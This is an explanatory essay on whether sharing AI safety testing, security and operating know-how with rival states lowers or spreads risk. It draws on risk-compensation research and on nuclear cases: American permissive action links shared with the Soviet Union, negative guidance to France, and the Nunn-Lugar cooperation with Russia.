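# Sharing AI safety know-how with other states: does it contain risk or spread it?

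## The question and the terms it needs

Safety know-how is knowledge of how to test, secure and safely operate a dangerous technology, as distinct from the technology itself. States that lead in nuclear technology have shared some of their safety know-how with other states, including rivals, since the 1960s, and governments and companies now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect sharing to prevent accidents and thefts whose effects would cross borders, while opponents expect it to speed up the recipient's development of the technology or embolden the recipient. A single transfer can have all of these effects, so the dispute is mostly about which are larger, and when.

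Suppose a company asks for help from a developer in another country that has some of the world's strongest AI models. The company's own models trail by several months. It wants to see the tests the developer runs before a release, learn how to protect a finished model from theft, and copy the procedures the developer's staff follow once a model is in use. The developer has a selfish reason to agree, because a dangerous virus grown with a model's help does damage wherever it spreads. But the company is also a competitor, and the two governments may be adversaries.

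Real proposals look much like this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that each side share its testing protocols and its methods of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). The two governments planned to exchange testing methods in a new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some evidence suggests a need for such sharing. Concordia, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year, according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. Some of the other five may run tests without reporting the results.

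### Testing, securing, operating

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where it could cause harm. Testers might ask a model several hundred virology questions and have biologists grade the answers, or see whether it breaks into a mock company network. Evaluations are meant to keep developers from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model.

Security know-how protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft on technology races between states, repeats the related point that a thief with a cyberweapon's code already has the weapon, while a thief with a physical weapon's design still needs materials and a factory. No sensible company will describe its own defenses to a rival, but *In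 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it could still share standards: cryptographic protocols, specifications for secure hardware, and ways for an outsider to check that the protection is adequate without seeing the weights.

Safe operation covers what happens once people use the model, including who can shut it down, what it may do unattended, and which incidents staff must report and to whom. Good rules on these points keep a fault from growing into an accident. Bucknall and colleagues judge written protocols of this sort easier for rivals to share than evaluations, because protocols mostly codify what both sides already know. That reduces the risk of leaks, but it also limits the benefit, since the recipient learns little.

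Much of this know-how is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by working with those who have it rather than from documents. An experienced tester can often tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because someone set the task up badly, but would struggle to write down how. A donor who sends only a manual may therefore transfer very little safety know-how. Sending engineers for six months transfers more, but also gives them more opportunity to share knowledge unrelated to safety.

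### How help can lower risk

The most obvious benefit of sharing safety know-how is fewer accidents. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes two kinds that would affect other countries: failures of autonomous military systems that set off a crisis, and breakdowns of AI systems that large parts of the world economy depend on. Better security abroad also means fewer stolen models. A developer gains little from guarding its own model perfectly if criminals can steal one that is nearly as capable from a careless company elsewhere.

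Help can also keep a government from misreading an accident as an attack. For example, a foreign company's AI agent might malfunction and break into the control network of an electricity supplier. The affected government may have only hours to decide whether this was deliberate. If the company keeps proper logs and knows whom to call, it can show that the break-in was a malfunction, which it could otherwise only assert.

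Sharing may also win concessions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programs and also helps states run them.) In the model, the two states can keep to the bargain without outside enforcement. When the reward for coming first is high, though, the bargain holds only for some sizes of the gap between them.

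### How help can raise it

Opponents worry most about capability gain, which occurs when help meant to make a recipient's technology safer also increases what it can do. In RAND's example, a test of how well a model conducts cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to conduct them. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two versions of the worry. Joint work might push forward the most advanced AI everywhere, or it might improve the rival's position relative to the leader's. A government could worry about only one of these.

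Nuclear policy has a related pair of terms, which Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, and vertical proliferation is growth in the size or quality of an existing arsenal. In AI, teaching a company that already builds strong models risks vertical proliferation. If that company passes the material on to a country with no such models, the risk is horizontal proliferation.

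In theory, a gain in capability can sometimes improve safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states race to deploy a technology that could harm both, and each can wait, deploy a safer version or deploy a more powerful and riskier one. When the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When hostility is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, catching up raises the risk. A laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), is consistent with the first of these results. A donor would need to know its rival's position in the race and how hostile it is before taking reassurance from the model.

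Help can add to risk even when no technical secret gets out. One reason is fungibility, which means that aid frees the recipient to spend its own money and staff on something else. If the developer supplies the tests, the foreign company can move its six testers to the team building the next model. Help can also look like approval. Customers and ministries may take the developer's involvement as a sign that the company's models are sound, and a government that assists a program will find it harder to object to it later.

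The donor may also expose its own weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a joint study of how AI-driven cyberattacks would affect a country's digital infrastructure. Such a study needs detailed knowledge of the infrastructure, which an attacker would also want. They add that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in software the two sides build together.

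### Risk compensation and the seat belt

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes each risky act seem safer. It differs from moral hazard, where people take risks because someone else will bear the harm. The standard example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who studied the first American car safety rules, issued in 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared that with how many did. He found the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after regulation began. In a later interview (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*), he summed up the result as more accidents, each less harmful, and no net change in driver deaths.

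Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the claim slightly differently, as extra deaths outside the car cancelling out the lives saved inside it. This version is the closer parallel to safety aid, because a recipient's neighbors are in roughly the same position as the pedestrians. Robertson disputes the finding and cites other research in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars.

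Later studies mostly found the same effect, but a smaller one. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some offsetting behavior. They note, however, that these tests used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers with the new equipment were the ones driving faster. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says the remaining argument is over the size of the response in particular cases. The seat belt literature therefore justifies looking for risk compensation, but it gives little reason to assume that the response cancels the benefit.

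Competition could make it larger in AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which each developer trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes any given system safer, but a developer with rivals close behind then gives up some of that gain, possibly all of it, to build a more capable and riskier system. The exception is a developer so careless that it has already pushed performance as far as costs allow. It can't push further, so every safety improvement lowers the risk, which means modest help reduces risk most reliably when it goes to the most reckless recipient.

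Modeling Cooperation says the gain can turn into a loss in the model but considers this highly unlikely in practice. Stafford and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. In their model, a small safety improvement can tempt a state into deploying a more dangerous version than it otherwise would have, which raises total risk. Once the technology passes a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. Bitter enemies reach that level sooner because they need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version. These results come from mathematical models, and no one has yet checked the assumptions behind them against what real recipients of safety help did.

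### A worked example

Suppose a recipient runs ten AI systems, and each has a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The expected number of accidents, meaning the average over many such years, is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. Suppose safety aid then halves the accident rate.

| Situation | Systems | Yearly accident rate | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before aid | 10 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Aid, no expansion | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
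| Aid, expansion to 20 | 20 | 1% | 0.20 |
| Aid, expansion to 25 | 25 | 1% | 0.25 |
| No aid, expansion to 25 anyway | 25 | 2% | 0.50 |

If the recipient responds to the safer systems by running 20 of them, the total risk returns to its level before the aid, and at 25 it is a quarter higher. In general, aid that cuts the accident rate by a fraction *r* breaks even when the number of systems grows from *n* to *n*/(1 − *r*). Aid that cuts the rate by 90% therefore breaks even when the number of systems grows tenfold, and aid that cuts it by 20% breaks even when the number grows by 25%.

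In the last row of the table, the recipient would have run 25 systems with or without help, so the aid cut expected accidents from 0.5 to 0.25 and was a success. An observer who only counts systems before and after the aid will see the same growth whether or not the aid caused it, but only growth that the aid caused counts against it.

Accidents can also become more severe if the recipient uses its safer systems for more important jobs. If each accident does 50% more harm, the break-even point drops from 20 systems to about 13. If each does twice the harm, the benefit disappears even without expansion. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) gives the extreme case of a rock climber who is bound to fall, so chalk for her hands only lets her fall from higher up. Safety measures do increase the harm if failure is certain and they are sure to postpone it until the system is more powerful,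 but the argument weakens if the chalk might prevent the fall or give her time to fix a rope.

### Why nuclear cases, and where AI differs

Help with AI safety is too recent to have much of a record. Nuclear help has a record covering decades, and it also involved rival states, a shared danger and dual-use technology, which can serve peaceful or protective purposes as well as harmful ones. Writers on AI already borrow from it, as in the phrase "Permissive Action Link for AI", which refers to the coded lock that blocks unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

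The nuclear comparison is inexact in several ways. Software can be copied at almost no cost. Acton counted fifteen states that operated plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from spent fuel, and estimated that developing a meaningful enrichment capability would cost a few hundred million dollars or more, even with stolen designs. A set of AI tests can be sent by email, and the donor cannot take it back. The same is true of the technology itself when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Hall argues in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of such models limits any safeguard that depends on the developer's control.

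Private firms lead in AI, whereas governments, according to Acton, were central to nuclear technology from the start. The potential donor of safety know-how is therefore often a company, which has commercial reasons to withhold it that no foreign ministry has. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information with each other to stop Chinese competitors from training models on their models' outputs.

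AI also has no scarce material to guard. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can compare what a plant holds with what it should hold. Advanced chips come closest to an equivalent, since governments can count and restrict them, but a finished model can run on different chips from those that trained it. A donor of AI help therefore can't learn what the recipient has done by tracking material, as a donor of nuclear help sometimes could.

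Each nuclear case therefore needs the same four questions. First, did the donor transfer equipment, documents, or people's time? Second, what did the recipient do afterward, both with the help and with the money and staff it freed? Third, what would have happened without the help? This question is usually the hardest, and people already disagree about it for AI. RAND concedes that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Fourth, how closely does the case resemble AI? The answer depends heavily on whether the safeguard, like a lock on a warhead, can be improved without improving the thing it guards.

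## Locks for Soviet nuclear weapons, 1961 to 1963

The record of safety help between nuclear rivals begins between 1961 and 1963, when the United States, during an arms race with the Soviet Union, told it about the coded locks on American warheads, called permissive action links (PALs). *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares this episode with three later ones to explain why the United States shared such technology with some states and withheld it from others.

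### How the early locks worked

The Americans developed permissive action links (PALs) with their own allies in mind. In 1960 a group from Congress's atomic energy committee toured European bases where allied aircraft carried American bombs. At a German airfield they found an armed aircraft on the runway, ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

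The first locks were mechanical, with a three-digit combination. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each hold half the combination. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, some interrupted an electrical circuit, and others covered the arming controls. Engineers then built an electromechanical switch for missile warheads. To enable the weapon, the crew plugged a portable unit into it and entered a four-digit number.

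Four digits allow 10,000 codes. A thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours, and would succeed on average in half that time. A thief who understood the wiring might not need the code, because engineers had only attached the early devices to the weapon's circuits and a skilled person could wire around them. An early PAL therefore mainly delayed a thief, giving someone time to recover the weapon.

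Later models were much harder to defeat because designers buried the lock deep inside the weapon and made it disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work in 1961 on a system that would ruin the weapon if anyone tampered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it could work. To copy this kind of PAL, another country would need more than a simple explanation of a combination lock, because a lock that ruins the weapon has to fit that weapon's particular design.

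President Kennedy ordered the locks for Europe four months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) commits the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. The order was secret, but six months later a senior Pentagon official described the locks in public.

### Why Washington wanted Moscow to have them

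During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the alternatives to locks were crude. American missiles in Turkey did not yet have permissive action links (PALs), and Turkish forces controlled the missiles, though not the warheads. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission. Soviet leaders also faced the risk that one of their own officers would fire without orders, and the warhead would probably land on the United States or an ally.

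This made the locks an unusual kind of aid, since the donor was also the most likely victim of an accident. An unauthorized launch might also start a larger war because, as Ding points out, a government in a crisis may mistake a nuclear accident for an attack and retaliate.

The administration used channels that needed no treaty. Pentagon officials helped journalists write articles about the locks, which Soviet readers could find. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American measures in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The message also spread through two meetings in 1963, one in Chicago and the other a Pugwash conference, part of a series at which scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament.

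Soviet engineers learned that a coded switch could keep a weapon inert and that the Americans thought it was worth the trouble. They could already build a hydrogen bomb, so they did not need a sample to build a four-digit switch. Telling them about the lock also revealed almost nothing about the American warhead behind it.

### The objection about full alert

Opponents of the plan argued that safer missiles would let Moscow go to full alert in a crisis. A government that does not trust its officers with usable weapons has to hold those weapons back, for instance by storing warheads away from missiles. Readying the weapons then takes time, which gives the other side some protection from sudden attack. With locks, the Kremlin could send the weapons out early and control them through the codes. This is risk compensation, as in the seat belt studies, except that planners would choose the riskier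 behavior deliberately.

American experience made the objection plausible. The US military resisted PALs for a long time, and accepted them partly because locks gave it more freedom to scatter weapons in a period of tension without losing control over their use. An enemy would struggle to destroy or capture all the weapons if they were spread across many sites.

The administration went ahead because it considered an unauthorized launch the greater danger. The objection also had a reasonable answer, which was that a Soviet leadership frightened enough to order a full alert would probably order one even without locks, and Washington would then much prefer the weapons to be locked.

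The strength of that answer depends on which danger is being considered. By the previous section's arithmetic, a lock that cuts the chance of an unauthorized launch by 90% lowers the total risk of one as long as the recipient spends less than ten times as long on alert. But a lock doesn't prevent a launch that the leaders themselves order, perhaps after a false warning, and that risk grows if locks encourage more frequent alerts. The objection was therefore strongest for people who worried more about Soviet leaders ordering a launch in a panic than about an officer launching without orders.

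Later events do not settle the matter. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union kept many long-range missiles in silos with fuel and warheads on board, ready to fire at short notice, which is the kind of readiness the opponents had feared. However, better fuels and hardened silos explain much of the change, and the United States had already made the same change with its own missiles.

### Did the Soviets adopt the locks?

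Western specialists later described coded blocking devices on Soviet strategic missiles, so Moscow evidently did come to use something like a PAL. The evidence that American hints were responsible is much weaker, and is largely that Soviet forces had similar locks after the Americans publicized theirs. Soviet leaders already had reason to want such devices, since the Communist Party had always worked hard to keep the army under its control. They might have reached the same solution a few years later without help, in which case the benefit of the transfer was having the locks those few years earlier.

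Sources give different dates for the sharing. Ding dates it to 1961–1963. A January 2021 draft of the final report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise it on AI and defense, puts it in the 1970s. The commission may have been thinking of a 1971 agreement in which both governments promised to maintain and improve their arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use. Both dates could be right if the Americans raised the subject more than once, but the uncertainty about timing makes it hard to connect the sharing to a result.

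A country can also have locks without relying on them, as the American record shows. In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, the secretary of defense learned that many of the short-range weapons in the area still had no PALs. Installing them took two more years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the unlocking code at American missile silos was eight zeros for years. The Air Force later denied this. Since the country that invented the locks was so slow to install them, a Soviet decision to adopt them in the 1960s would not show how many Soviet weapons had them or whether crews used them properly.

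The Soviet Union probably gained some security from the American effort and almost certainly did not gain better warheads. No one knows whether it prevented any unauthorized launches.

### Ding's theory

Other scholars explain decisions to share or withhold by what the donor stands to lose. Ding lists the usual worries: help with safety might look like approval of nuclear weapons and so encourage other states to build them, the recipient might adopt a riskier posture, and the donor's leaders might suffer politically at home. Agnew, who later ran Los Alamos, thought the benefits clearly outweighed such worries. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told reporters in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran.

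Ding does not dismiss these motives, but he argues that they leave out whether the donor is able to help. A donor can share a simple device by announcing that it exists and roughly what it does, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest. A complex device, such as a modern PAL, is part of the weapon. To install one, engineers need knowledge, much of it tacit, of how the lock interacts with the firing system, what could set it off by mistake, and how to test it without damaging the warhead.

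Sharing this knowledge is difficult because the people who have it also know how to build bombs. An American specialist who explains where to put the lock may reveal something about the American warhead, and the foreign engineer who asks has to describe their own weapon. Both could give away a weakness. In Ding's account, scientists can manage these exchanges only if they have already worked together enough to trust each other and to know which subjects to avoid. Without such contact, help with a complex device fails even when both governments would benefit from it.

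He tests the argument on four cases, using interviews with participants and archival records.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | Technical contact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple | Weak | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared |

The Soviet case matters most to the theory because sharing went ahead even though relations between the governments were at their worst. If hostility alone decided the matter, the United States would have refused. Comparing Russia with China is also useful, because both were established nuclear powers and possible adversaries of the United States, but only Russia got help with complex devices, through years of exchanges between weapons laboratories.

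These four cases cannot separate all the possible causes, though. The only simple technology is in the only early case, so the effects of complexity and date cannot be separated. Close contact between scientists may also result from politics. American and Russian scientists worked closely in the 1990s because both governments wanted them to and Washington paid for much of the work. Perhaps governments permit close contact where they already intend to share, so the contact helps carry out the decision rather than causing it. None of the four cases involves a government that refused to share after its scientists had worked closely with the other side for years, which would help to separate the two explanations.

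The United States is also the donor in every case. A Chinese or French donor might behave differently, because American law restricts the release of nuclear weapons information unusually tightly and the American laboratories had far more to teach than most.

The main limitation of Ding's theory for judging whether help reduces risk is that it explains only whether the United States shared the technology. It does not explain whether the recipient had fewer accidents, guarded its weapons better or became more willing to put them on alert. The theory could be entirely correct even if the help was useless or harmful.

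### France and negative guidance

American help to France in the 1970s shows how engineers can discuss a complex device without handing over the design. In a method called negative guidance, French scientists described approaches they were considering, and the Americans indicated whether each was worth pursuing.

Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor of international relations, revealed the arrangement in the journal Foreign Policy in 1989. According to the Dutch magazine De Gids (1989), he first heard of it in conversations with senior American and French officials. He called the help covert and argued that it broke a 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, which implicitly allowed such cooperation only with Britain. The White House replied that the cooperation was confidential rather than covert, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Ullman accepted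 that the Americans had been careful to stay within existing limits on disclosing certain kinds of information. Negative guidance fit that position because the Americans could say that they had only commented on French ideas.

Documents have since confirmed much of the story. The historian William Burr published more than fifty declassified American papers from 1969 to 1975. Tertrais writes in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that they date President Nixon's decision to help France to 1970 and confirm the use of negative guidance, which former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had already mentioned in his memoirs. This evidence is far better than the evidence for the Soviet locks, at least about what the donor did.

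People can easily underestimate how much such guidance gives away. Suppose engineers have four possible approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and each takes a year to test. Working alone, they will need two and a half years on average. If a foreign colleague tells them in an afternoon which three to drop, they will need one year. The colleague has saved them an average of eighteen months without describing a design. Similarly, ten truthful yes-or-no answers can identify one possibility among 1,024.

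The same conversation can help a state build a lock or a better warhead just as easily, and France received help with more than safety. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the fuller version of Tertrais's article, says the United States is also believed to have told France about the missile defenses around Moscow, which French missiles would have had to penetrate. Washington wanted a stronger French force, so vertical proliferation was part of the purpose. A donor that wants to improve only safety would have to limit the topics it discusses more strictly than the United States did with France.

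Some officials thought safety should have come first. John Morse, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO affairs, wrote in 1971 that he could not understand why Washington had not pressed the subject of weapon safety with the French earlier. He thought the United States should discuss it with interested allies at all times and occasionally "even with our potential enemies".

### A permissive action link for AI

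The Soviet locks have become a precedent for people who want to share AI safety technology with rivals. One of them is Jason Matheny, who has suggested looking for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was the first head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the time of CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, an interview about AI policy.

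The commission applied the idea to military systems. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a summary of one chapter of its final report, recommends research on standard ways to stop unauthorized people from operating or reprogramming such weapons. The January 2021 draft adds that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". The commission expected both countries to field systems less thoroughly tested than American ones and worried that a malfunction could escalate an unintended conflict.

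A PAL makes a warhead harder to misuse without making it more powerful. In the draft, the commission was not sure that AI has an equivalent technique, one that lowers the risk of accidental escalation without also making the system fight much better. A coded lock on a drone might qualify. More reliable target recognition probably would not, since it would improve deliberate attacks as well as prevent mistaken ones. The commission proposed to judge each technique separately.

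The analogy also assumes that the recipient wants the safeguard. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to want control over their own officers, and a lock had few drawbacks for them. A government would presumably welcome a device that keeps thieves from using its drones. It might be less keen on one that makes a drone wait for human approval, because competition, as the commission notes, pushes designers toward systems that react faster and leave people less time to intervene.

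A safeguard's complexity also affects how easily states can share it. If Ding is right, developers can share a safeguard with a hostile state if it is simple enough to describe in a speech, but one that depends on how they trained a particular model will require long contact between the people who build such models. The early PAL is therefore a good precedent only for simple safeguards. The exchanges with Russia in the 1990s, which took years and required the consent of both governments, are a closer match for complex ones.

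Finally, a PAL protects a physical object, and a thief who enters too many wrong codes into a modern warhead ruins it. But someone who has copied an AI model's weights can attack the safeguard on one copy and start again from another whenever an attempt fails.

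## Nunn-Lugar and the warhead exchange with Russia

The contact between weapons laboratories that Ding considers decisive in the Russian case grew out of an emergency. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons stayed where they were, which was now in four countries instead of one. Blanton and Savranskaya (2016), in *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked*, count 3,429 warheads outside Russia. On paper this made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers in the world, according to DTRA's *With Courage and Persistence*, though Moscow still held the launch codes. (DTRA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, is the Pentagon office that ran much of the American response.)

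Nuclear material was easier to steal than a warhead and harder to count. Hecker (2017), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, puts the Soviet stock of fissile material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, at more than a million kilograms. An accounting error of 0.001% in a stock that size is ten kilograms, which is enough plutonium for a bomb. The state could also no longer properly pay the hundreds of thousands of people who worked in the nuclear complex. State funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*.

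### What the law paid for

About a month before the Soviet Union finally broke up, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on helping the Soviets transport, store and dismantle nuclear, chemical and other weapons. The effort that grew out of it was called Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), and three departments came to share the work.

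The Pentagon dealt mostly with the weapons. It helped eliminate missiles and bombers under the START I arms treaty, secure weapons storage areas, and build a store for nuclear material taken out of warheads (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The Department of Energy worked on guarding and accounting for such material at other sites. *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium* explains that Russia had already begun to improve security there but had very little money, while the other former Soviet states were much less able to do the work. The State Department ran science centers in Moscow and Kiev, which gave weapons scientists research grants so that they would not sell what they knew. By 2005 the United States had spent about $7 billion on securing Russia's nuclear weapons.

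Russia accepted this help cautiously. According to the Stimson Center, it first agreed to take armored blankets to cover warheads on trains returning to Russia from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It later accepted 50 kilometers of fencing with microwave sensors. The Defense Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after Russia's warheads, insisted on shipping the fences to the sites and installing them itself because it was not ready to tell Americans about the sites.

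DTRA kept a running count of results. The final version, DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces in part, includes these totals for May 2013:

| Item | Starting stock | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
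| Missile silos eliminated | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Warhead storage sites upgraded | n/a | 24 | 24 |
| Warhead shipments by train | n/a | 616 | 829 |

These are outputs, things the program did, and they need to be read with some care. A deactivated warhead has left service but may still exist, since Russia dismantled its warheads itself and did not let Americans watch. An upgraded site has new equipment, but that is little evidence that the guards switch it on.

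### Did it prevent thefts and sales?

The program aimed to prevent anyone from stealing or selling a nuclear weapon, its material or the knowledge to build one. In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) reports that in the first 25 years no one stole, sold or diverted a nuclear weapon, that the complex lost very little nuclear material and that few secrets leaked. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, led much of the cooperation, so he has an interest in its reputation. Still, no theft of a Soviet warhead has been confirmed.

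His claim about material is harder to check. Police and security services repeatedly seized weapons-grade material, including in Georgia and Moldova in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011, according to The Moscow Times (2013). No single seizure involved enough for a bomb, but many of the sellers said they were offering a sample of a larger quantity. They may have been lying to raise the price. Still, each seizure proved that security had failed somewhere, and the record of seizures leaves out any smugglers who weren't caught.

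The record is patchiest on the spread of weapons knowledge. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) describes Danilenko, who spent three decades at a Soviet weapons institute and was suspected of helping Iran's nuclear program, which he denied. For biological weapons, Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet program had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern. The former director of one institute admitted in a memoir that he was desperate enough in 1992 to offer his services to the Chinese embassy. Interviewees in the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had traveled to Iran.

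Scientists could also pass on knowledge without leaving home, and a grant that persuades them to stay in Russia does not control whom they teach. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warn that the danger was shifting from emigration to the training of foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg, citing national security.

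Even if Hecker is right on every point, it is hard to say how much of the good result the aid produced. Direct technical talks with the 12th Main Directorate began only in April 1995, and the big improvements to its sites came later. Russia's warheads therefore got through the worst of the collapse, from 1992 to 1995, with little American equipment beyond blankets and containers. Soviet custody practices, and officers who took them seriously, must explain much of that. Aid may have mattered more for civilian sites holding nuclear material, where security was weaker to begin with.

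The strongest case that Nunn-Lugar affected proliferation comes from outside Russia. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia, which prevented horizontal proliferation to three states. American money paid for much of the transport and dismantling. But the three governments also received security assurances and came under heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow, so the money was one of several causes.

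### The survey of Russian scientists

One part of the program, the effort to prevent brain drain, got something close to a test. Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Livermore weapons laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. In a memo on the project, PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they say they had seen no evidence that the brain drain programs were effective, and little systematic study of the threat. By then the programs had been running for about a decade.

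In a 2004 lecture that the Wilson Center summarized, Ball said that 21% of the scientists surveyed would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Half of the sample had received Western grants, 12% had applied and failed, and 38% had never applied. Among those with a Western grant, 12% would consider moving, compared with 25% of everyone else. (Two groups of equal size would give an overall figure of about 18.5%, so the 21% probably comes from a slightly different set of answers.) Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while past work on weapons made no difference.

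Ball concluded that "the programs work." The gap of 13 percentage points is large, but grants may not have caused it. Western funders chose which scientists to support, and a scientist who seeks out Western colleagues may never have wanted to move to North Korea. Failed applicants would make a better comparison because they also wanted Western money, but the lecture's figures combine them with people who never applied. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian grants, which is some evidence that the gap reflects more than the ability to win funding.

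The survey also left out the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, which included the laboratories that designed the bombs. The State Department's science center program paid for the survey, which was evaluating the program's own grants. The answers may also overstate how many scientists would go to a country like North Korea, since saying yes in a survey is much easier than moving there.

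*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) treats the programs as a success overall but stresses that a fifth of respondents would still consider going to a rogue state. This caution seems right. Even if grants did cut the share of willing scientists from 25% to 12%, 120 of every 1,000 recipients would remain willing, and a hostile program may need only a few of them.

### Did the aid pay for new Russian weapons?

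The main criticism of Nunn-Lugar concerned fungibility. Critics in Congress argued that if Washington paid to scrap Russia's old missiles, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones. The sponsors had anticipated this, and the 1991 law required the president to certify that a recipient was committed to putting substantial resources of its own into dismantling weapons and to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia because it doubted Russian compliance with arms treaties, and new projects stopped until Congress allowed a waiver.

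How much money aid frees depends on what the recipient would have spent without it. If the United States supplies a $10 million fence for a site where Russia would otherwise have spent $2 million, the aid frees at most $2 million. By this reasoning, the critics' case was strongest for the missile work, because START I required Russia to eliminate launchers regardless of who paid. Their case was weaker for fences and accounting, which no treaty required.

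Defenders replied that Russia would have spent very little on any of it. The 1994 agreement on warhead safety, described later in this section, gives them some support. Olga Vorontsova of the weapons laboratory at Sarov recalls in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that Russia was meant to share the costs but could not afford to in the 1990s. Her laboratory did pay for some projects itself. Defenders also pointed out that most aid arrived as equipment and services, so officials could not simply pocket it or buy missiles with it. That answers the worry about theft but not the one about fungibility, because a donated fence frees Russian money for other uses just as cash does.

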